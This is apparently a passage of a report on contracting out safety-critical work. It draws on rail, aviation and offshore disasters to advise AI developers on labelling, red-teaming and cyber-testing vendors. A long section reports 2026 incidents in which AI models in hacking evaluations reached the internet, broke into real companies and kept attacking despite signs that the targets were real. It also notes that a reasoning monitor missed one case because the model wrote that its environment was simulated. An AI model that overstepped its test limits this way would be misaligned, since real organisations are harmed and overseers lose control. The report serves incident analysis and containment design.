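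A letter from December 1999 had warned that Railtrack's own track standard was not enough to guard against this kind of cracking. An auditor who checked only compliance with the standard could therefore have passed a dangerous rail. Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to safety offences and was fined £10 million, later cut to £7.5 million according to the trade magazine Building. A court also convicted Network Rail, as Railtrack's successor, so hiring a contractor had not relieved the client of its legal responsibility.

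Kemp thinks the official inquiry concentrated too much on maintenance. Train designers, operators and track managers had each made choices that affected how fast rails cracked, and after privatisation no single organisation was responsible for the combined effect. Strict commercial contracts also discouraged their engineers from working out a compromise together. But the problem partly predated the contracts, since British Rail had never listed this type of cracking in its train specifications either.

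After taking over in October 2002, Network Rail first tried to write better contracts. It took back the main decisions about which track to renew and left inspection and routine repairs to the contractors. Coucher said this was working very well in East Anglia. But maintenance cost 50% more in real terms in 2003–04 than in 1995–96, and Network Rail concluded that it could cut costs only if it controlled the work directly. Network Rail (2003) announced on October 24 that it would take over maintenance from seven contractors, with about 18,500 staff. About 16,000 had transferred by July 2004, according to the European Services Strategy Unit's *Network Rail takes over outsourced rail maintenance*. Track renewal stayed with contractors because Network Rail considered it specialist work with several competing suppliers.

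In the area around Reading, the first to move maintenance in-house, train delays over 24 weeks fell by 38% from the previous year, compared with about 20% elsewhere. Coucher, who was in charge of the change, said that in-house maintenance did not account for all of the improvement. Delays are also only an indirect measure of safety.

The later safety record looks even better, with no fatal collisions, derailments or overruns from 2008 to 2019, according to *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020). In-house maintenance may have contributed, but the track had begun to improve earlier. In 2003, when contractors still did most of the maintenance, the rate of broken rails was the lowest for 40 years, according to *Privatisation Improved the Railways*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank. Inspections had become more frequent after Hatfield. Network Rail then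 replaced and ground rails more intensively than either of its predecessors, which Kemp says required a 200% increase in subsidy. In-house maintenance also failed seriously in 2007, when badly maintained points (the movable rails that switch trains between tracks) caused a fatal derailment at Grayrigg.

It is also unclear whether privatisation made the railway more dangerous overall. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, found fewer accidents of every type than expected, but more deaths in collisions and derailments because of one severe crash, at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Evans also reviewed research on rail restructuring in several countries and found few studies and no evidence of harm. This research covers the whole reorganisation of the railways, so it could miss a harmful effect of the maintenance contracts if other changes made trains safer.

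Fatal train accidents are also too rare to settle the question. Evans estimated their frequency in 2019 at 0.17 a year. At that rate, the chance of five years without one is about 43%. If a change in maintenance doubled the risk, the chance would still be 18%, and managers who saw no fatal accidents in that time might conclude that nothing was wrong.

The crash is better evidence about how to manage contractors than about whether to use them, because Railtrack could not tell good maintenance from bad and would have had the same difficulty with any contractor. Coucher himself saw nothing wrong with contracting out maintenance if the client specifies how to do the work and makes more of the decisions. He also advised that "you should never outsource a broken problem". A developer whose own staff cannot agree on what counts as a dangerous answer will not solve that problem by sending the conversations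 to a vendor.

### Which AI work to keep

Labelling tasks are better suited to contracting out when the developer can easily check the work. Drawing boxes around pedestrians is a good task to contract out because the developer can define a correct box precisely and have someone redo a sample in minutes, so a careless vendor would soon get caught. Judging whether a chatbot responded well to a suicidal user is much harder to check, because experts may disagree and a careless rating looks just like a careful one. A developer should do this work itself or, if the work needs more people than it can employ, supervise the contracted raters closely and avoid paying a fixed price per rating.

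The developer should keep the rating guidelines and the records of past mistakes in-house. Hart and colleagues give foreign policy as an example of work that changes too unpredictably to contract out. A government that had hired a firm to conduct it would have to renegotiate whenever circumstances changed, and the firm could charge heavily each time. Similarly, a developer that discovers a new kind of dangerous answer on Friday will want raters to look for it on Monday, and should be able to change their instructions without first negotiating a price.

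Whether to contract out red-teaming is harder to decide. A report that lists no weaknesses might mean that the AI model is robust or that the testers barely tried, which is a reason to keep the work in-house. Paying for each weakness found gives testers a reason to search, but it rewards ten easy discoveries more than one difficult one. On the other hand, red-teaming depends on inventing new attacks, and in Hart and colleagues' model, contractors have a stronger incentive to innovate than in-house staff.

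Outside testers also have advantages unrelated to incentives. A developer may need a virologist or a specialist in electricity grids for only three weeks a year. A firm that tests several companies' models sees a wider range of failures than any one developer does. Mercor, for example, has several developers as clients and could try an attack that worked on one company's model against another's, if its confidentiality agreements allowed it.

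The developer's own testers may also hesitate to delay a release that their colleagues have worked on for months. Outside testers are less close to that work, although a vendor that hopes for another contract is not fully independent either. The certification of new trains for Britain's privatised railway shows that independence is not enough. Suppliers had to appoint an independent body to confirm that their trains met the standards. Kemp says these bodies had a "tick box" culture and recruited people to check compliance rather than to understand the science behind it.

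A developer that wants independent testing should therefore pay for the testers' time whatever they find, let them choose some of the tests, and have them report to someone who is not responsible for the release date. It also needs its own red team. Outside testers may not know how the model was trained or which weaknesses the developer has already fixed, and someone at the developer has to be able to tell a serious test from a token one. Without such people, the developer would be in the same position as Railtrack's managers, who could not judge their contractors' work. Any vendor that runs models also needs a secure evaluation environment, given the escapes of 2026.

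Self-driving car companies face the same questions when they staff remote assistance. According to their replies to Senator Markey, Waymo relies on vendors in the Philippines for about half of its remote agents, while Aurora uses only its own employees.

Much of this work is easier to check than a chatbot rating. If Waymo keeps the camera footage and the agent's answer, a reviewer can later see whether the answer was right. Waymo can also set a response time limit in the contract. It is harder to specify how alert an agent must be at the end of a shift, or how well an agent must know American traffic rules. A vendor could save money by scheduling longer shifts or shortening the training, and the effect might show up only in an unusual situation.

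Using staff abroad may even improve safety. Midnight in San Francisco is afternoon in Manila, so a Philippine team could cover the American night while wide awake. But noon in San Francisco is three or four in the morning in Manila, so a team there would have to work through the night to cover the American day. The hours that agents work may therefore matter as much as the country they work in.

Waymo sensibly sends difficult events to its American team, but this works only if someone recognises that an event is difficult. The question about the school bus in Austin must have looked routine, yet the agent answered it wrongly. That agent was in Michigan, so keeping the work in the United States would not have prevented the mistake. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus, regardless of where the agents are or who employs them.

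### What a vendor's safety record reveals

Many industrial clients screen contractors on safety before they may bid, a step called *prequalification*. They typically look at past injury rates, insurance claims and written safety policies. Philips and Waitzman (2013), in *Contractor Safety Prequalification*, surveyed American companies and found that about 14% of contractors failed the screening. Some companies never rejected anyone on safety grounds. Half of the respondents said they might skip the screening if it left them with too few bidders. Philips and Waitzman thought the worry about too few bidders was often exaggerated, since three or four are enough for a competitive price on an ordinary job, and two may be enough for an attractive one.

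An injury record seems like the obvious thing to check, but it barely separates safe small firms from dangerous ones. Suppose a firm has 20 full-time workers and a true rate of 3 injuries per 100 workers a year. It should expect 0.6 injuries a year. If injuries happen independently, the probability of a year with none is:

$$P(0) = e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$$

A firm of the same size that is twice as dangerous should expect 1.2 injuries, and its chance of a clean year is still:

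$$P(0) = e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30$$

If half the firms on a client's list are of the safer type, a firm with one clean year has only a 65% chance of being one of them. With three clean years the chance rises to 86%, but a client that required three would reject 83% of the safer firms.

Larger firms have the same problem to a lesser degree. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analysed 17 years of injury data with the help of ten construction companies and concluded that recordable injuries are "almost entirely random". They compare a company that had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours of work, a rate of 1.4 per 100 full-time workers, with one that had 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, so a client cannot be confident that the second company is safer. They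 also found no discernible link between injury rates and deaths. A vendor that makes few minor mistakes may likewise be no better than others at preventing a catastrophic one.

Philips and Waitzman reached a more favourable conclusion about past records. Using data from a prequalification company, they found that a contractor with twice another's past rate of lost-workday injuries had an 87% higher current rate. But they used logarithms of the rates, which are undefined at zero, so they had to drop every firm with a rate of zero in either period, and their result cannot help a client interpret a clean record.

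Dropping those firms may also have exaggerated the link. One injury gives a 10-person firm a rate of 10 per 100 workers and a 1,000-person firm a rate of 0.1. If only firms with injuries in both periods remain, every 10-person firm will have a high rate both times, and past rates will seem to predict current ones even if luck caused all the injuries. Philips and Waitzman acknowledge that earlier researchers had generally not found such a close relationship and that others need to confirm their result.

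### Whether safety policies are a better guide

Clients can also ask what a contractor does to prevent injuries. Manjourides and Dennerlein (2019) studied more than 2,100 construction firms that had completed a prequalification survey run by ConstructSecure. Seventeen of the questions were about safety management, such as whether the firm had a full-time safety manager and a defined safety budget. Among firms that could be expected to have injuries, each extra point on these questions was associated with a 9% lower rate of recordable injuries, or 5% after adjustment for trade and other factors. The number of written safety programmes, on topics such as eye protection and falls, was not consistently related to injuries.

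This is some reason to ask about safety management and ignore the length of the safety manual. The researcher Wilbanks also examined the common practice of reviewing contractors' written safety programmes and found it inadequate. But the evidence for the management questions is weak too. Firms reported most of the information themselves, and a firm that exaggerates its safety management may also leave injuries out of its log, which would create a false link between management scores and injury rates. The unadjusted correlation between management scores and recordable injury rates was only −0.04. Half of the firms scored at least 15 out of 17, so the questions did little to distinguish between them.

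*Correlation Between Safety Climate and Contractor Safety Assessment Programs in Construction* (Sparer, Murphy and colleagues, 2013) tested whether ConstructSecure's overall score reflected what workers experienced. The researchers surveyed 401 workers on 26 building sites in Massachusetts about safety climate. On a scale from 0 to 90, workers at high-scoring companies rated safety climate 71.0 on average, and workers at low-scoring companies rated it 70.6. The correlation between a company's score and its workers' answers was 0.085 across all workers and only 0.16 at companies where the researchers had surveyed at least five people.

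The study did not measure injuries, so the score might still predict them. The "low" group also included companies with scores as high as 86 out of 100, which would make a difference between the groups harder to detect. Even so, a client that relied on the score would have learned almost nothing about whether workers thought their supervisors took safety seriously. ConstructSecure's software evaluates a company's written policies, but it cannot measure whether workers on the site know about them.

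Screening may be more useful for improving contractors' safety than for choosing between contractors. In a sample of 114 firms, Philips and Waitzman found that twice as many prequalification requirements were associated with a 16% lower injury rate, and suggested that contractors improve to qualify. This sample also excluded firms with no injuries, and clients with more requirements may attract contractors who were already safer. A client can also use contractors' screening answers to find gaps that it must fill itself, such as by supplying a safety supervisor to a contractor that has none.

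### What to ask an AI vendor

An AI vendor's injury rate is even less informative, because bad ratings and missed weaknesses mostly hurt people other than the vendor's workers. But a developer can collect more evidence about bidders than a construction client can, because ratings are far more common than injuries. It can pay each bidder to rate 500 conversations for which its own experts have already agreed on the right answers.

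Suppose one vendor gets 3% of the 500 test conversations wrong and another gets 6% wrong, the same twofold difference as between the two 20-person firms. The developer should expect about 15 mistakes from the first and 30 from the second. If it rejects any vendor that makes more than 22 mistakes, it will accept the better one about 97% of the time and reject the worse one more than 90% of the time. The test should include plenty of dangerous and ambiguous conversations, because a vendor could do well on 500 easy ones and still misjudge the few that matter.

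A vendor may assign its best people to the trial and cheaper ones to the contract. The trial therefore needs to go with questions whose answers the developer can verify and write into the contract:

- Who will do the work? Ask for the number of people, their relevant experience and how many of last year's staff have left. Require the vendor to get approval before replacing the people who took part in the trial. ESMOR's warehouse guards are the reason to define "experience" narrowly.
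- How did you arrive at the price? Ask for the minutes allowed per task and the hourly pay behind the bid. If a careful rating took the developer's own staff six minutes and the vendor has budgeted for two, the low price is a warning.
- What problems have you reported to a client recently, and may we speak to that client? A vendor that has done thousands of hours of safety work and never raised a concern may not be listening to its workers. Ask also whether workers may contact the developer directly, and refuse any term that forbids it.
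- For testers, which other companies pay you, and what share of your income would come from us? A firm that would lose half its revenue if it displeased the developer is a poor choice for an independent evaluation.
- What will we have when the contract ends? The developer should own the guidelines, the raters' notes and the record of mistakes, and its staff should be able to use them without the vendor's software. Railtrack had to manage its contractors without most of the engineering records.
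- Which other firms or platforms will you use? The developer needs their names, locations and tasks, including any platform of self-employed workers.

Subcontracting can undo the developer's screening, because a carefully assessed vendor may pass the work to someone else. It also makes screening much more expensive, as Philips and Waitzman found in construction. If five vendors bid, each with four possible subcontractors that each have four possible subcontractors of their own, the developer would have to assess up to 105 firms to approve a single chain of three.

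The simplest solution is to prohibit the vendor from subcontracting safety judgements and allow at most one layer of subcontractors for other work. The vendor should have to get the developer's written consent before adding a subcontractor, and the subcontractor should accept the same terms as the vendor on staffing, access and reporting. A recruitment agency that only finds workers needs less scrutiny than a firm that supervises them, but the developer should still know its name.

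Developers could also share the cost of screening. Philips and Waitzman recommend that outside organisations assess contractors once on behalf of many clients, which suits an industry where the big buyers share many suppliers. A shared assessment could cover a vendor's ownership, subcontractors, staff turnover and security. Each developer would still have to run its own trial, because a vendor that labels street scenes well may still judge medical advice poorly.

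## Agreeing who controls each hazard before work starts

Even a carefully chosen vendor can have an accident if it and its client each assume the other has dealt with a hazard. ValuJet, an American budget airline, had hired SabreTech to refurbish some of its aircraft in Miami. On May 11, 1996, a fire broke out among boxes from SabreTech in the cargo hold of ValuJet Flight 592. The plane crashed in the Everglades minutes later, killing all 110 people on board.

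The boxes contained chemical oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' masks in an emergency. A generator makes oxygen through a chemical reaction that also heats its casing enough to start a fire. SabreTech's mechanics had removed these generators because they had expired, but most had never been activated and still could be.

According to the NTSB's 1997 report on the crash, ValuJet's work card for the job warned about the heat and required a safety cap on any oxygen generator that had not fired. Mechanics at its contractor, SabreTech, had no caps but signed the cards anyway, and the generators went into cardboard boxes. A stock clerk tidying the area thought the generators were empty, and the shipping ticket described them that way. ValuJet was not authorized to carry hazardous cargo, but its ramp agent saw the ticket and accepted them.

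The hold was the last protection. It had no smoke detector or extinguisher because its designers expected a sealed compartment to starve any fire of oxygen, but this cargo produced its own oxygen.

Everyone who handled the boxes after the mechanics could reasonably assume that someone had already made them safe. The NTSB blamed SabreTech for how it prepared and labelled the generators, ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractor, and the Federal Aviation Administration for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds. It also found that ValuJet had not made sure its own staff and SabreTech's knew the airline did not carry hazardous materials. The warning on the work card reached the people who removed the generators but not the people who shipped them, and the signed cards gave ValuJet false assurance that the caps were on.

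### What American law requires of each company

The US process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers refineries, chemical plants and other sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Paragraph (h) divides duties between the host company and contractors who maintain, repair or renovate the equipment, or do specialist work on or near it.

The host must:

- evaluate the contractor's safety record and programmes before choosing it;
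- tell the contractor about the known fire, explosion and toxic release hazards of the job, and explain the emergency plan;
- control when the contractor's workers enter and leave the dangerous areas, and what they do there;
- check periodically that the contractor is meeting its own duties;
- keep a log of injuries and illnesses among the contractor's workers in those areas.

The contractor must:

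- train each worker to do the job safely, and explain the hazards and the emergency plan;
- record who received the training, when, and how it checked that they had understood;
- make sure its workers follow the site's safety rules;
- tell the host about any unusual hazard that its work creates, and any hazard that it finds.

The rule did not apply to ValuJet's aircraft, but the last of these duties, to report new hazards, would have helped most there. SabreTech's work had produced boxes of live oxygen generators, and a contractor with that duty would have had to tell the airline about them.

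The rule exempts contractors whose services do not affect process safety, such as caterers and laundries. A developer could apply the same test to its vendors, requiring a detailed agreement with a firm that labels dangerous medical advice but not with one that cleans its offices.

Paragraph (h) requires the host to disclose the hazards it knows about, but it does not require the two companies to name one person who controls each hazard on a given day. Many hazardous industries use a second procedure for that.

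### Permits to work, and how they failed on Piper Alpha

A *permit-to-work* is a signed form that allows named people to do one job, in one place, for a limited time. Before the job starts, the person in charge of the plant lists the hazards, has the equipment shut off from anything that could make it dangerous, and signs the form. The person who will do the work signs to accept the limits. After finishing, that person returns the form, and the plant's operator inspects the equipment before cancelling the permit and using the equipment again. If the work stops before it is finished, the operator suspends the permit and the equipment stays out of use.

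Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, had such a system. On July 6, 1988, its operators had shut down one of two pumps that handled condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. One permit covered maintenance on the pump, and a second covered a safety valve that a contractor's team had removed for testing. The team had not finished when the shift ended, so they left a metal plate over the open pipe where the valve had been and suspended their permit.

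That night the other pump stopped and would not restart. The operators found the permit for the first pump's maintenance, saw that the work had not really begun, and decided they could put the pump back into service. They did not know that its safety valve was missing. Staff kept suspended permits in a different office, and neither permit referred to the other. In 1990, Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that condensate most likely leaked around the plate when the operators started the pump. The explosions and fires that followed killed 167 people.

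Each team had filled in a form, but the night shift had no single place to see everything that made the pump unsafe. Cullen also found that staff regularly did not follow the written permit procedure, and that managers had assumed it was working because no one reported problems. A permit system therefore needs someone to check now and then that the equipment is in the state the forms describe.

### How models reached the internet from Irregular's tests

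In 2026 a similar gap arose between several AI developers and Irregular, a vendor with offices in Israel and the United States that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Many of its tests are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers switch off some of a model's safeguards for these tests so that they can measure everything it can do. That leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for everyone outside it.

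Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its prompts that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. This was false because a "misunderstanding" with Irregular had left the machines connected without either company knowing, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic found out only because of another company's accident. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents:

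- In four runs, Irregular's fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data.
- In one run, a model called Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site that programmers download from. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company.
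- In one run, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, looked for others online and broke into an unrelated company. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic told Irregular and the three companies on July 27. The two companies that it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting records for an outside investigation, in a set of runs that it had not known were connected to the internet. That brought the total to seven runs, and the earliest break-in had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

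Other developers had used the same vendor. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about a case much like Anthropic's first. According to OpenAI (2026), its model had also been given a prompt that ruled out internet access, and it broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Meta confirmed a case on August 5. During a test in early July, its model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness in a company's website, read information there and changed the database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

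*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". But in a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's own containment, its detection of unusual activity and how it decides to reduce a model's guardrails for a test. The NTSB had similarly treated ValuJet as having its own duty to oversee the contractor that made the mistake.

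Google's case took the longest to become public. On August 7, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Six weeks later, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into the protected systems of three companies during a test in May. Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real (Xinhua, 2026, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*).

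These break-ins were rare. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, with the break-ins usually happening after hundreds of steps. Someone reading a small sample of the records would probably have missed them. The open connection should have been much easier to find, because either company could have tried to load an outside web page from a test machine before the run began.

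Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves at least thousands of simulations of several models. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, cited time pressure and said that the isolation controls "were not configured", in EconoTimes' paraphrase of a Bloomberg report. A tight schedule makes a skipped check more likely, but it is a weak excuse for skipping one that takes minutes. Clients are also partly responsible for the schedule, so a developer that wants results in two days should ask which checks the vendor can finish in that time.

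### The dispute over what caused the incidents

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (the model's tendency to act as its developer intends). Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise, which was arguably reasonable given the prompt. The newest of the three models had stopped on its own, which gave Anthropic "cautious optimism".

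By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It reported two faults in the models: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

The new view rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a point in its original run and changed the evidence it saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the internet was real, although it acknowledged more often that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns. Opus 4.7, the model in the four matching-name runs, had recognised that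 its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret. But the gap between the models counts against Irregular's position that the incident showed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. Google likewise did not consider its own case an example of misalignment.

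A separate accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, happened without any misconfiguration. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that models could download tools as a real attacker would. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for 2 of the 19 unsanctioned events that AISI identified. The prompt named the networks that the models were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet.

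So a model can overstep even when its prompt contains no false statement, although vague limits may have contributed in this case too. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of the detection. The activity in Irregular's environments went unnoticed for far longer.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still thinks that its incidents would not have happened in a properly sealed environment, and they would also have been less serious if every model had stopped at the first sign of a real target. The difference matters mainly for deciding who has to fix what, since Irregular can seal a network but cannot retrain Claude. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults in its published model reports. A refinery that knew of similar faults in its pipes would have to tell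 the contractor before work began, and a developer should likewise brief its testers on how a model tends to misbehave. Such a briefing would have been incomplete here, because Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the problem was.

An outside investigation may settle some of this. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the records and allowing employees to share confidential information. The agreement was for eight weeks from around early September, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

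### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular published its own explanation in August, saying that its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but that "human oversight" had let a match through this time. It argued that the public disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario and were therefore "not materially separate incidents".

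That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario and only one involved a matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also noticed that Irregular had given three reasons for the matching name: its staff had made a mistake, the real site was too obscure to find, and new sites can appear after a test is written. One of the remedies Irregular proposed was to recheck names before every test, which would directly address only the last of these.

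The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says that the model received its target's internal addresses. Anthropic says that no prompt stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search. Both statements could be true, because giving a tester an address to start from does not rule out searching elsewhere. Human testers would probably have understood the address as a limit. The accounts do not establish whether anyone at Irregular chose to give the machines internet access or simply never turned it off.

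Woodward criticised Irregular for listing improvements without dates, named owners or any way for outsiders to confirm them. If nobody in particular is responsible for improving the monitoring, it could easily fail as the original isolation did. Other security specialists were blunter. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called the post "full of excuses", and Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec said that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problems before selling tests.

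Irregular deserves some credit for acting quickly once it knew. It disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular also cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new containment process. The company has a reasonable argument that some tests need internet access, because real attackers use it and a test without it may underestimate how dangerous a model is. But that argument supports tests where both companies have agreed to the access, and the models in these tests were told in their prompts that they had no internet access.

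### What Anthropic now asks of testing partners

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. It restarted the tests with a set of practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

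- *Isolation.* The model runs in a hardened environment with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the environment. Someone verifies this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes too far.
- *Trial escape.* Before the evaluation, the partner has the model look for weaknesses in the environment's configuration and then try to get out, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. The model has orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
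- *A solvable task.* The partner confirms that the challenge has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target will often look for another way.
- *Explicit limits.* Every prompt states which targets, actions and networks are allowed.
- *Live monitoring.* An automatic monitor that has the limits of the exercise watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks the limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

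Anthropic wants partners to write the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If someone forgets to disconnect a machine, the instruction still applies, but the factual sentence becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat the real internet as a simulation. The shipping ticket for ValuJet's oxygen generators had the same weakness, because it described the canisters as empty and the people who relied on it had no reason to look inside.

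Live monitoring should cover the network as well as the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that read the reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated. The new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviours.

Several of the practices resemble a permit-to-work. The limits in the prompt define the job, the isolation check happens before work starts, and the monitor can stop the work. The trial escape goes further than an ordinary permit because it has the model attack the barrier to test it. This is sensible when the hazard can search for gaps by itself, as OpenAI's models did before they reached Hugging Face.

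The published list is weaker on dividing responsibility. It requires someone to verify the isolation before every evaluation but does not specify whether that person works for Anthropic or the partner, whereas a permit is signed by both sides. The list also has no equivalent of the contractor's duty under 1910.119(h) to report hazards it finds, so a partner could discover an open connection, close it without reporting it, and still have followed the practices. The American rule also requires the host to evaluate the contractor's performance periodically. Anthropic promised in July to do more rigorous assurance work with vendors but has not said how often it will check them. The rule is also law, while the listed practices are commitments that one company asks of its partners.

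Government guidance fills some of the gaps. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). They include testing the monitors, verifying containment before restarting after an incident, contacting affected parties and notifying the government. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI, which was running its tests itself and not through a vendor, tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests before resuming most of them.

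### A responsibility sheet for one test

The developer and vendor can combine these ideas on one page. Suppose the developer hires the vendor to run a capture-the-flag test 2,000 times over three days, with no internet access. Before the first run, the two companies fill in a sheet like this one, with a name and phone number beside each job title.

| Hazard | Who controls it | Who verifies it | Proof kept | Who may stop the run |
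|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test machines can reach the internet | Vendor's network engineer blocks every connection except the one to the model | Developer's security engineer tries to reach several outside addresses from inside a test machine before each batch | Time-stamped log of the failed attempts, with a copy of the network settings | Either engineer |
| A fictional target has the name of a real organisation | Vendor's scenario writer uses web addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register | A second vendor employee searches for every name on the day of the test | Dated search results | Either employee |
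| The prompt is wrong about the environment or sets no limits | Developer's evaluation lead writes the prompt | Vendor's network engineer compares it with the actual settings | The exact prompt, signed by both | Either signatory |
| The task has no solution within the limits | Vendor's scenario writer | A vendor tester who did not write the task solves it in the finished environment | Record of the solution | Vendor's test lead |
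| The model attacks something outside the limits | Vendor's monitoring lead runs a monitor that ends the run automatically | Developer's safety researcher stages a harmless violation before the start | Time of the alarm and time the run ended | The monitor, or anyone on duty at either company |
| Someone outside is harmed and does not know | Developer's incident lead contacts them | Vendor's incident lead checks the evidence and confirms that nobody is missing from the list | Log of calls and replies, with the records of the run | Either incident lead, for all related tests |

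One person controls each hazard, because two people who share a job may each leave it to the other. A different person verifies the control, and for the most dangerous hazards the verifier works for the other company. The verifier has to test the control directly. A security engineer who only read the settings, or asked the vendor whether the network was closed, would be relying on indirect evidence, as ValuJet did with paperwork.

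The sheet would probably have prevented most of the known incidents at Irregular. The developer's engineer would have tried to load an outside page, succeeded on the first attempt, and refused to sign. If the engineer had missed the open connection, the network engineer could have caught it when comparing the prompt's claim of no internet access with the real settings. The sheet would be less reliable against a model that can find an unknown flaw in the environment, so it also covers the monitor and the right to stop.

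Of these checks, trying a few addresses takes minutes, but solving the task and staging a violation could take most of a day, and Anthropic's trial escape could take longer. If the turnaround is 48 hours, the developer has to start counting the 48 hours after the signatures or accept fewer runs.

Both companies should see the same live copy of the sheet, including lapsed checks, so that a night shift does not have to search another office for them. On Piper Alpha, suspended permits were kept in a different office. A signature covers only the settings the verifier tested. If a vendor engineer opens a connection overnight to install a missing tool, the runs stop until the developer's engineer has tried the outside addresses again.

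## Training, supervising and including contracted workers

A responsibility sheet can assign every hazard to someone, but the people it names and everyone who works under them still need to know how to do the job safely. Clients and contractors often disagree about who should train them. An explosion in Texas in 1989 led to a public argument about this in American refineries and chemical plants, and to an unusually detailed study of how plants and contractors trained and supervised contracted workers.

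### The Pasadena explosion

On October 23, 1989, a contractor's crew was clearing blockages from a reactor at the Phillips 66 chemical complex in Pasadena, near Houston. The reactor made polyethylene, a plastic, which drained out through six pipes called settling legs, three of which had clogged. A compressed-air valve at the top of each leg could shut the leg off from the reactor. Phillips had a procedure for isolating a leg before anyone worked on it, according to *Phillips 66, Pasadena, USA. 23rd October 1989*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator.

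At about 1 p.m., flammable gas escaped through the valve on one of the legs and exploded. Oil & Gas Journal's *PHILLIPS HOMES IN ON PASADENA BLAST CAUSE* reports that Phillips found evidence that someone had removed the valve's lockout device and reconnected its air hoses. FBI tests showed that the hoses were connected the wrong way round, so the valve would have opened when the control-room switch was set to "closed".

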